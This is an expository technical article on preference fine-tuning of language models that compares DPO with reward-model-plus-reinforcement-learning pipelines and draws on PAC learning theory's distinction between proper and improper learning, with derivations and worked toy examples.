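# Proper and improper learning in the optimisation of language-model policies

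## Policies, reward models and preference data

Preference fine-tuning is usually the last stage in training a large language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers show people two of the model's responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to favour the kind of text people chose. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

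Two training routes start from these pairs. The direct route adjusts the language model itself, raising the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones. The two-step route first trains another network, a reward model, to predict people's choices. It then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The two-step route often gives the better model, even though it starts from the same human judgements, takes more computing and has more parts that can go wrong. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons with this surprising result and offers an explanation. It uses a distinction from learning theory between proper learning, where the learner must pick its answer from the class thought to contain the right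 one, and improper learning, where it may pick from a larger class.

### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the text generated so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning terms, this next-token rule is a policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. This setting is much simpler than most in reinforcement learning because actions have no uncertain effects; the new state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

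Write a response y as a string of tokens a₁, a₂, …, a_T. Its probability under a policy π is the product of the token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(a₁|x) · π(a₂|x, a₁) · … · π(a_T|x, a₁, …, a_{T−1})

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of a response of several hundred tokens is tiny even when the response is excellent, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens, and compare it across responses or policies.

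### From choices to scores

Nobody in this process gives a response a mark out of ten. To get from choices to scores, both routes usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference in reward between two responses is the log odds that the higher-reward one is chosen. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The model has to allow for disagreement between people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the hired labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

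Fitting a reward model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of each pair, that amounts to minimising

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is ordinary logistic regression, in which the input is the difference between two scores and the label is which response won. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding to r any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit unchanged, and the direct route relies on this property.

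Bradley-Terry is an unsafe assumption. Swamy and colleagues adopt it for most of their analysis, but they call it unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, which is how developers gather preferences at scale.

### The objective and its solution

Suppose that a reward function is in hand. Simply maximising it would be a mistake, because a learned reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those it was trained on. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

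maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. β is often small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it at 0.05, and lowers it to 0.0325 for the larger reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty.

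The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting the formula for π_r into the objective and rearranging turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the KL term involves π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π_r.

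A toy case shows what the formula does. Let there be just two possible responses, a dull one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 2. At β = 1 the solution gives the good response a probability of 45%. At β = 0.5 it gives 86%. A policy of this form is soft-optimal: better responses gain probability, but worse ones keep some. And a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only reweights what the reference policy could already write. (Some of the theory swaps the KL penalty for a bonus on entropy, the spread of the policy's choices. That is the same formula with a reference policy that treats all responses alike.)

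Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. The proof also assumes that π can be any policy, but a network of a given size can represent only some policies. The training methods therefore try to approximate the solution in different ways.

### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a way to aim at this target without a reward network. DPO is the best-known form of the direct route, and its loss follows from the solution above in three steps.

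1. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

2. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The intractable sum is gone, and the probability of a human choice now depends only on π_r and π_ref.

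3. Replace the unknown π_r with the network being trained, π_θ, and fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:

L_DPO(π_θ) = −Σ log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This loss is the same logistic regression as the reward model's loss, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The weight on each pair is close to 1 if the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues dropped the weighting, the model could degenerate.

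They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. If π_ref gives every response some probability, then for any reward function, exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref) differs from it by a quantity depending only on the prompt, and such a difference affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. In theory, then, the direct route solves the same problem as the two-step route, and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, from "literally the same data". The theorem again allows π to be any policy, so it does not cover the case where π has to be a particular network.

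### Explicit and implicit reward models

The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is meant literally. Either of two constructions turns a language model into a scorer of responses.

A language model uses a large network to convert text into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final layer to convert that list into next-token probabilities. An explicit reward model replaces the final layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output, so it can score text but no longer generate it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes feeding in the prompt x and the entire response y and taking the output at the last token as the score. This score is r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, where h(x, y) is the hidden representation and u the weights of the head. The reward model can differ in size from the policy. The InstructGPT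 team used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all its policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

An implicit reward model keeps the language model's architecture unchanged and scores a response as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), computed from the token probabilities. Any policy trained with DPO can therefore be used to score text, including text from other models. Swamy and colleagues also study a version without the reference policy, in which the score is the sum of the response's token log-probabilities. They call scores summed over tokens "local" and scores from a scalar head "global".

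Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that an implicit reward model and one with a scalar head can be trained from the same starting network, on the same pairs, with the same loss, and differ only in the last stage of the calculation. Raising an implicit score means raising the probability that the policy writes that response, and since probabilities sum to one, some other responses must become less likely. A scalar head can raise the score of one response without having to lower the score of any other.

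### Training and selecting with a reward model

Online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the classic two-step route, and InstructGPT is the standard example. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs each time, and the team fitted an explicit reward model to these rankings. Finally, the team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score better than expected, while limiting the size of each shift. The reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies at every token. The method is "online" because the policy trains on its own current output rather than on a fixed set of old responses. The reinforcement learning used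 about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. One practical advantage of a reward model is that it can score responses to prompts for which nobody has compared responses.

Online DPO keeps the reward model and the sampling but drops PPO. In the version Swamy and colleagues ran, the policy generates 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses form a new preference pair for the standard DPO loss. The policy that generated the responses is also the reference policy.

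This recipe is useful to theorists because it uses the DPO loss for both routes, so a difference between them can no longer come from PPO. That removes a confusion in the early evidence. Rafailov and colleagues had reported that DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries of forum posts and PPO won 57%, the opposite of today's pattern. But in their test on film-review sentiment, PPO fell behind DPO even when it trained on the true reward, so the weakness presumably lay in the optimisation rather than in a reward model.

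Some studies labelled "online versus offline" do not compare the two routes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the system refreshes the copy of the policy that writes the responses, from every training step (fully online) to never (offline). Frequent refreshing gave clearly better results. But in their instruction-following experiments, a ready-made reward model ranked the responses in the offline condition too, so the result is about the freshness of the responses and leaves open what a reward model contributes. Online AI feedback, a method described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), differs from the puzzle because a second language model judges each fresh pair of responses. Its judgments add information from outside the original data,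 so it would not be surprising if they helped.

The second step does not require reinforcement learning either. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential reweighting to a short list of candidate responses, where the sum in Z(x) is easy to compute, and trains the policy to match the resulting probabilities.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the top one, without training a policy. This too reweights the reference policy. If Q is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than y, and ties are negligible, the probability of y is multiplied by N · Q^(N−1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N−1)/N, and that it beats a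 single reference response at most N/(N+1) of the time. For N = 25, those limits are about 2.26 and 96%. The reward model itself determines these wins, so the win rate would be lower under human judges if the reward model were flawed. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that no policy at the same KL divergence can improve on that win rate by as much as one percentage point. The drawback is that every query requires N responses. Researchers value the method mostly for evaluating reward models, because policy training does not affect its results.

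### What the detour could add

When the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that the direct route uses, it is a processed version of those pairs. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. Online training does add fresh responses, but the policy generates them and the reward model labels them, so they contain no human judgement that was not already in the pairs. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the soft-optimal policy step by step without sampling any responses. By this argument, using a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, so any advantage it has must come from something else.

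## Proper and improper learning in learning theory

An intermediate step that adds no information can still change which answers a learner considers. Learning theorists have studied this effect since the 1980s, mostly on problems far simpler than language modelling, such as inferring the hidden rule that labels strings of bits. Searching a larger class of rules than the one containing the hidden rule sometimes requires more data but less computation. On other problems, a learner needs fewer examples if it can answer with a rule from outside the original class.

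### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed the standard framework, which now goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It starts with a set of possible inputs, say all strings of n bits, and a target function f that labels each input 0 or 1. The learner does not have f. It has a concept class C, a set of functions that contains f, and m independent inputs from an unknown distribution D, each with its correct label. From these it produces a hypothesis h, whose error is the chance of a wrong label on a fresh input:

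error(h) = P(h(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D

An algorithm PAC-learns C if its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution D, every f in C, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. ε allows for rare inputs that a sample may omit, and δ allows for an unlucky sample that badly misrepresents D. The number of examples the algorithm needs is its sample complexity. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits the framework with the then new idea that running time matters as much as the number of examples.

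The assumption that f belongs to C is called realisability. Learning requires some assumption of this kind, because if every label were an independent coin flip, no amount of data would help predict the next one.

The algorithm chooses its output from the hypothesis class H. A proper learner always outputs a function in C, while an improper learner may output something else, although Servedio requires the hypothesis to be quick to evaluate. Whether an algorithm is proper depends on the class, so the same algorithm can be proper for a large class and improper for a smaller class inside it.

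### A bound for finite classes

Suppose that H is finite and that the learner always finds some member of H that agrees with every example. It then meets the PAC guarantee whenever

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To prove the bound, we call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A particular bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

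The bound on the number of examples grows only logarithmically with the size of H, the class the learner searches. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 169 examples for a class of a million functions and 307 for a class of a trillion. It depends on the size of the whole class, so it stays the same even if the target lies in a small subset of H.

The bound also does not depend on how hard it is to find a hypothesis that fits. Servedio illustrates this with the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which is very rich but can be learned from a polynomial number of examples if the learner has time to try every circuit.

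### Three-term DNF formulas

The standard example of a class that is cheap in data and expensive in computing is the three-term DNF formula (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form). Such a formula labels a string positive if the string fits at least one of three patterns. Each pattern, or term, is a list of conditions on single bits, all of which must hold. Over six bits, one such formula is

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₅) ∨ x₆

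where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Each variable occurs in a term as itself, negated or not at all, so n variables allow 3ⁿ terms and at most 3³ⁿ formulas. That gives ln|H| ≤ 3n · ln 3. For n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 690 examples, out of more than a million possible strings.

The difficulty is finding a formula that fits the examples. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn this class unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists believe. They showed that a fast proper learner would also solve a graph-colouring problem. For formulas with three terms, this can be the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the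 same colour.

The translation gives each vertex i a variable xᵢ. The string with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else becomes a positive example. For each edge, the string with 0s at its two ends and 1s elsewhere becomes a negative example. If the graph has a valid colouring, a formula with one term per colour fits these examples. The red term is the conjunction of the variables of all vertices that are not red, and the other two terms follow the same rule. A vertex's string satisfies the term for its own colour. An edge's string could satisfy a colour's term only if both ends had that colour, which the colouring rules out. For a triangle with one vertex of each colour, the formula is (x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂).

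Conversely, any formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring. One can assume that the formula has no negated variables and colour each vertex by the first term that omits its variable. If two joined vertices had the same colour, the edge's string would satisfy that term, which is impossible because the string is a negative example.

A learner becomes a colouring algorithm if all these examples have equal probability and ε is so low that a single mistake exceeds it. An approximately correct formula must then fit every example, so the learner must find a fitting formula whenever one exists. Pitt and Valiant proved the same hardness for every number of terms from two upwards. For k of four or more, learning k-term formulas remains hard even if the learner may answer with 2k − 3 terms.

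### The same rules in a larger class

Using a 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula does remove the difficulty. Such a formula is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. Every three-term DNF formula has an equivalent 3-CNF formula, with one clause for each way of choosing one condition from each term and joining the three with "or". The six-bit formula above has terms with three, two and one conditions, so it becomes six clauses, including (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₆). The two formulas are equivalent because if some term is true, every clause contains a true condition from it, and if all three terms are false, each contains a false condition, and the clause made of those three is false.

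Fitting a 3-CNF formula is easy. With n variables, there are at most (2n)³ possible clauses, or 64,000 for n = 20. The elimination algorithm, which goes back to Valiant's paper, starts with the conjunction of all these clauses, deletes every clause that some positive example violates, and outputs the rest. It never deletes a clause of the true formula, since every positive example satisfies it. The output therefore rejects all negative examples, and it accepts the positive examples in the sample because no clause they violate remains.

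This learner is improper for three-term DNF, and its guarantee is much weaker. A 3-CNF formula is a subset of the (2n)³ possible clauses, so ln|H| ≤ (2n)³ · ln 2. At the same n, ε and δ, the bound is about 444,000 examples, more than 600 times the bound for the DNF class.

Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough. The larger one is also loose, because (2n)³ counts reorderings of the same clause separately and includes clauses that are always true. Removing these duplicates and always-true clauses leaves 9,920 clauses, which lowers the bound to about 69,000.

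Improper learning does need some of the extra examples, though. Let the target be a formula that is always true, such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₁, and let the inputs be the 1,140 strings of 20 bits that contain exactly three 0s, all equally likely. Every example is positive. The clause xᵢ ∨ xⱼ ∨ xₖ is false on just one of these strings, so the elimination algorithm keeps the clause and labels that string negative until the string appears among the examples. After 690 examples, the algorithm still mislabels about 55% of inputs on average, and it needs around 2,600 to reach 10%. Any three-term DNF formula that fitted the same 690 examples would have error of at most 10% with probability 95%, though finding such a formula may be hard.

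It is an open question whether an efficient learner for three-term DNF needs that many examples. According to Servedio, no learner for k-CNF can succeed with a number of examples whose exponent in n grows more slowly than k, except when k is close to n. But this lower bound concerns arbitrary k-CNF targets and does not carry over to k-term DNF targets. For those, an algorithm that is polynomial in both n and k remains conceivable, although for constant k nobody has improved on the nᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾ running time in four decades.

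A more general question is whether using more data than the statistical minimum can provably reduce computing time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer studied this question in 2012. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) shows that extra data can do so for the problem in its title, where the rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold and the inputs have few non-zero entries. For inputs with three non-zero entries, its efficient algorithm uses on the order of n²/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

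Changing the output class does not always make efficient learning possible. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, point out that a target that is hard to learn with one hypothesis class may be efficiently learnable with another, as happened with DNF. But they also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are targets that no efficient algorithm can learn, whatever form its hypotheses take.

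### When improper learners need fewer examples

In the DNF example, the improper learner needs more data but runs faster. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) proved in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* that, when there are many possible labels, answering from outside C can help even if computing time is unlimited and the target is certain to lie in C.

Their construction takes N items and a hidden set A that contains half of them. Every item in A has the label "A", the name of the whole set, and every other item has the label \*. A single example from A therefore reveals the entire rule. If the sample contains only items labelled \*, an improper learner can predict \* for everything, which no function in the class does because every allowed set contains half the items. This prediction errs only on members of A. If these had total probability above ε, the chance that m examples would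 miss them all is below (1 − ε)^m, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. With the earlier tolerances that is 30 examples, however large N is.

A proper learner must choose a set of N/2 items. Suppose D never generates a member of A and makes all the other items equally likely. Every label is then \*, and the learner must identify which half of the items never occurs. With 1,000 items and 30 examples, it can rule out at most 30 items, so its guess will mislabel nearly half of future inputs on average. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that any proper learner for this class needs on the order of (N + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Only an improper learner can learn the infinite version of the class.

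With two labels the gap is far smaller. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A learner that outputs any consistent member of C needs at most on the order of (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The best known lower bound lacked the log(1/ε) factor, and for decades nobody knew whether any learner could match that bound.

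Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that an improper learner can achieve the optimal sample complexity. The learner splits the data recursively into subsamples with large overlaps, fits a classifier from C to each, and labels new inputs by majority vote. The resulting classifier can easily fall outside C. For example, if C consists of intervals on a line and the three classifiers are the intervals from 1 to 4, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, the majority accepts the last two intervals but not the gap between them.

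Voting helps because classifiers trained on partly separate data rarely err on the same inputs. If one classifier errs on a large region, the other's data will include many examples from that region, so its error there will be small. Hanneke compares the vote from one branch of the recursion with a classifier from another branch. Wherever the overall majority errs, a random pair of this kind errs together with probability at least 1/12. The majority's error is therefore at most twelve times the average chance of a joint error, which is low because the two were trained on partly separate data. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) later showed that careful splitting is unnecessary. Bagging, a textbook method from 1996 that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote, achieves the same rate.

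Some proper learners do equally well. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, showed that the support vector machine, a proper learner for rules that divide space by a flat boundary, reaches the optimal rate. They also identified a property that determines, for most classes, whether a proper learner can avoid the extra factor log(1/ε). Any set of labelled inputs that no function in C can fit has a smallest subset that no function in C can fit. If the size of this subset has a fixed limit across all such sets, then under general conditions a proper learner can avoid the factor. For intervals the limit is three, because a negative point between two positive ones excludes every interval. Other classes have no limit, and for these, proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the factor. With two labels, the extra factor never has to be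 larger than log(1/ε), up to constants.

### Logistic regression

The improper-learning result closest to preference fitting concerns logistic regression, since reward models and DPO both minimise a logistic loss. Foster, Kale and colleagues studied the online version in *Logistic Regression* (2018). In each of n rounds, the learner receives an input, predicts the probability of each label and is then shown the true label. Its regret is its total log loss minus that of the best fixed linear predictor, chosen in hindsight from those with weight norm at most B. A proper learner must choose a weight vector before it receives the input.

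Two proper methods were known for models with p weights, one with regret of order B√n and the other with regret of order p · e^B · log n. Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that this exponential dependence on B is unavoidable for proper learners, whose regret can be as large as order √n once B reaches order log n. The improper algorithm of Foster and colleagues achieves regret of order p · log(Bn). With p = 10, B = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the expressions for the two proper methods come to 1,000 and about 2 million, and the expression for the improper algorithm comes to about 115.

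The algorithm averages the predicted probabilities of all the linear predictors, weighting each predictor by the probability it assigned to the labels so far. To see why this works, suppose there are only K predictors, with equal starting weights. The probability that the average assigns to the whole sequence of labels is the mean of the K predictors' probabilities for that sequence. This mean is at least 1/K of the best predictor's probability, so the regret is at most ln K (about 6.9 for a thousand predictors), regardless of the number of rounds. A continuous version of the argument covers all linear predictors.

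The averaged prediction is not linear in its log odds. For example, if two one-variable logistic predictors have weights 1 and 3, the average of their probabilities has log odds of 1.67 at x = 1 and 2.74 at x = 2. A linear predictor's log odds would have doubled to 3.34.

Foster and colleagues showed that the method runs in polynomial time but called it impractical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) presents an algorithm that needs less computation. Before predicting a label, the algorithm adds the new input to the fit twice, once with each possible label.

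The proper learner's disadvantage depends on the model being wrong. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that the 2014 lower bound exploits misspecification, meaning that no linear predictor describes the data correctly. When a linear predictor does describe the data correctly, the size of the weights has a very different effect. The lower bound is therefore no reason to expect proper learners to do badly in the realisable case.

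### Two uses of the word "improper"

An improper learner may output something outside C, but it need not search a larger class to do so. Hanneke's learner takes a vote among members of C, and Foster and colleagues average linear predictors. In both cases the combination falls outside the original class, but the analysis depends only on that class's size or dimension. The 3-CNF learner instead searches a much larger class than the target requires and accepts any member that fits the data. Maximum likelihood over a needlessly large class is improper in the same way, and so is DPO if the good policies form a small part of what the network can represent.

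Of the forms of improper learning, only fitting over a larger class always enlarges the uniform-convergence bound. This bound limits the gap between sample error and true error for every function in the searched class at once, so it holds for whichever function the fit selects. It grows with the class because each added function is another that might fit the sample well by chance. For a finite class H, the increase comes from the ln|H| term.

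The bound covers the worst way of choosing among functions that fit the data, and an actual algorithm may choose better. If the class in the hidden-set example is enlarged so that A may be any set of items, including the empty one, a learner that picks the smallest set consistent with the data still needs only 30 examples. A learner that picks the largest consistent set fits the data just as well but needs a number of examples that grows with N. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) concludes that, with many labels, uniform convergence and learnability are not equivalent. A larger class weakens the guarantee, but the number of extra examples a particular algorithm needs depends on which of the fitting functions it tends to pick.

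## When a reward model followed by reinforcement learning equals direct likelihood training

Training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same result as direct likelihood training if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues prove this both with and without a reference policy. Their theorems appeared in a March 2025 preprint and then, with different assumptions, in the ICLR 2026 conference version. The conference statements are more careful because they allow for several equally good solutions.

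### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. People compare A with B four times and choose A three times. They compare B with C four times and choose B three times. Nobody compares A with C.

The two-step route begins by fitting rewards. If p is the modelled chance that A beats B, the recorded choices have likelihood p³(1 − p), which peaks at p = 3/4. In the Bradley-Terry model, a chance of 3/4 means odds of 3 to 1, or a reward difference of ln 3, about 1.10. The same calculation puts B's reward ln 3 above C's. A's reward is then 2 ln 3 above C's, so A has a modelled 90% chance of beating C. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 9:3:1.

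The direct route uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. To fit the same choices, ln π(A) must exceed ln π(B) by ln 3, and ln π(B) must exceed ln π(C) by ln 3. The probabilities must therefore be in the ratio 9:3:1 again, and since they sum to one, only one policy fits.

The example now adds a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and sets β = 1. The two-step route multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward, giving 1.8 : 0.9 : 0.5. DPO requires π(A)/0.2 to be three times π(B)/0.3, so π(A) is twice π(B). In the same way, π(B) is 1.8 times π(C), so DPO gives the same proportions as the two-step route.

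| Response | Reward, with C set to 0 | Policy without a reference | Reference policy | Policy with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The equivalence does not depend on why people disagree. The minority votes could come from careless labellers or from a quarter of the population with the opposite taste, and both routes would fit the same fractions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general argument for annotators with different preferences. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's, so the two routes agree as long as they use the same β. If averaging those tastes were a mistake, both routes would reach the same bad compromise.

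### The set of implicit reward models

Let Π be the set of policies that a given network can represent, and R the set of reward functions that the reward network can represent. Swamy and colleagues define a third set, the implicit reward models that come from Π when there is no reference policy:

R(Π) = { r_π : r_π(x, y) = Σₜ log π(aₜ|x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), for some π in Π }

The sum is the log-probability of the whole response. Each policy therefore yields one reward function, and exponentiating that function recovers the policy. The theorems assume that R = R(Π), meaning that the reward network can represent exactly these functions.

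Taken literally, the condition is very strict. For every reward function in R(Π), the exponentials of the rewards sum to one over the responses to a prompt, which an ordinary reward model need not satisfy. For example, the exponentials of the rewards 2.20, 1.10 and 0 sum to about 13. Subtracting ln 13 from each reward gives −0.37, −1.47 and −2.56, whose exponentials sum to one. This shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the soft-optimal policy, so the proofs still hold if the two sets are equal up to a constant shift for each prompt.

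It is harder to say whether real networks meet even the relaxed condition. In experiments, Swamy and colleagues start the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and add one linear layer to the reward model. They call this a relatively faithful implementation of matching classes. The shared checkpoint makes a match plausible, but a scalar head and a sum of token log-probabilities are different functions of the same network and may not be able to express the same rewards. When the classes differ, the two routes can return different policies, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows with a reward class strictly larger than R(Π).

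### Soft reinforcement learning as a projection

Without a reference policy, the soft-optimal policy for a reward r has probabilities proportional to exp(r). Call this ideal policy π_r. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent it, and a lemma in the paper identifies what reinforcement learning finds instead. The proof reuses the rearrangement behind the soft-optimal formula, which holds for any policy π:

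KL(π ‖ π_r) = log Z(x) − (E[r(x, y)] + H(π))

where H(π) is the entropy of π and Z(x) is now the sum of exp(r) over all responses. Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π_r. Soft reinforcement learning therefore returns the member of Π closest to the ideal policy, and this holds for any Π as long as the optimisation is exact. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the target becomes the reference policy reweighted by exp(r).

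Statisticians call this a reverse-KL projection. In reverse KL, the average runs over the responses of the policy being fitted, whereas in forward KL, which maximum likelihood minimises, it runs over the data. The choice matters when the policy cannot match the target exactly. Suppose the network had to give B and C equal probabilities. The policy closest to 9:3:1 in reverse KL would give the three responses 72%, 14% and 14%, while the closest in forward KL would give them 69%, 15% and 15%. Reverse KL penalises a policy more heavily for putting probability on responses that are rare under the target, such as C.

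In this picture, direct likelihood training makes a single forward projection from the preference data onto the policies. In the two-step method, fitting the reward model is a forward projection from the data onto the reward models, and reinforcement learning is then a reverse projection onto the policies.

### The proof without a reference policy

The first theorem concerns a version of the direct route that maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the choices, with log π(y|x) as the reward. If R = R(Π), the two-step route can return exactly the policies that maximise this likelihood.

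1. The reward model and the direct route maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they have the same maximisers. Every best-fitting reward function is therefore log π̂ for some maximum-likelihood policy π̂. This step uses matching classes and exact optimisation of both fits.

2. The ideal policy for the reward log π̂ has probabilities proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂ itself. This needs no assumption, because the probabilities already sum to one.

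3. By the lemma, soft reinforcement learning returns the member of Π closest to π̂. Since π̂ belongs to Π, the smallest possible distance is zero, and only π̂ attains it. This step uses exact optimisation again, now of the reinforcement learning.

The proof assumes nothing about the people who made the choices. The equality holds even if their preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, Π contains no good policy, and the dataset has only ten pairs. The theorem does not require realisability in the usual sense, and collecting more or better-chosen comparisons could not break the equality.

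The equivalence depends on the entropy bonus having the right weight. At half that weight, the toy rewards give probabilities in the ratio 81:9:1 instead of 9:3:1, and direct likelihood training would need to use ½ log π(y|x) as its reward to match them. With no bonus, reinforcement learning puts all the probability on A.

Reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood have different objectives when there are no preference pairs and the model attempts problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the chance p of a correct answer, while maximum likelihood maximises log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore carries 100 times as much weight under maximum likelihood as under standard reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard objective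 as a lower-order approximation to the likelihood and offers a method that approaches the exact likelihood objective as it draws more samples. The equality in the preference setting thus relies on a fitted Bradley-Terry reward and a matching entropy or KL term, and does not extend to reinforcement learning in general.

Exact optimisation is also a strong assumption, because the likelihood may have no maximiser. In the toy case, each pair has four votes split three to one, so there is a best reward difference. Many preference datasets record just one vote per pair. If A won its only comparison with B, increasing A's reward relative to B's would always make the recorded choice more probable. When a network is flexible enough to fit every label in this way, no maximiser exists, and the two sets of optima that the theorem equates are both empty. The result of training then depends on where it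 stops.

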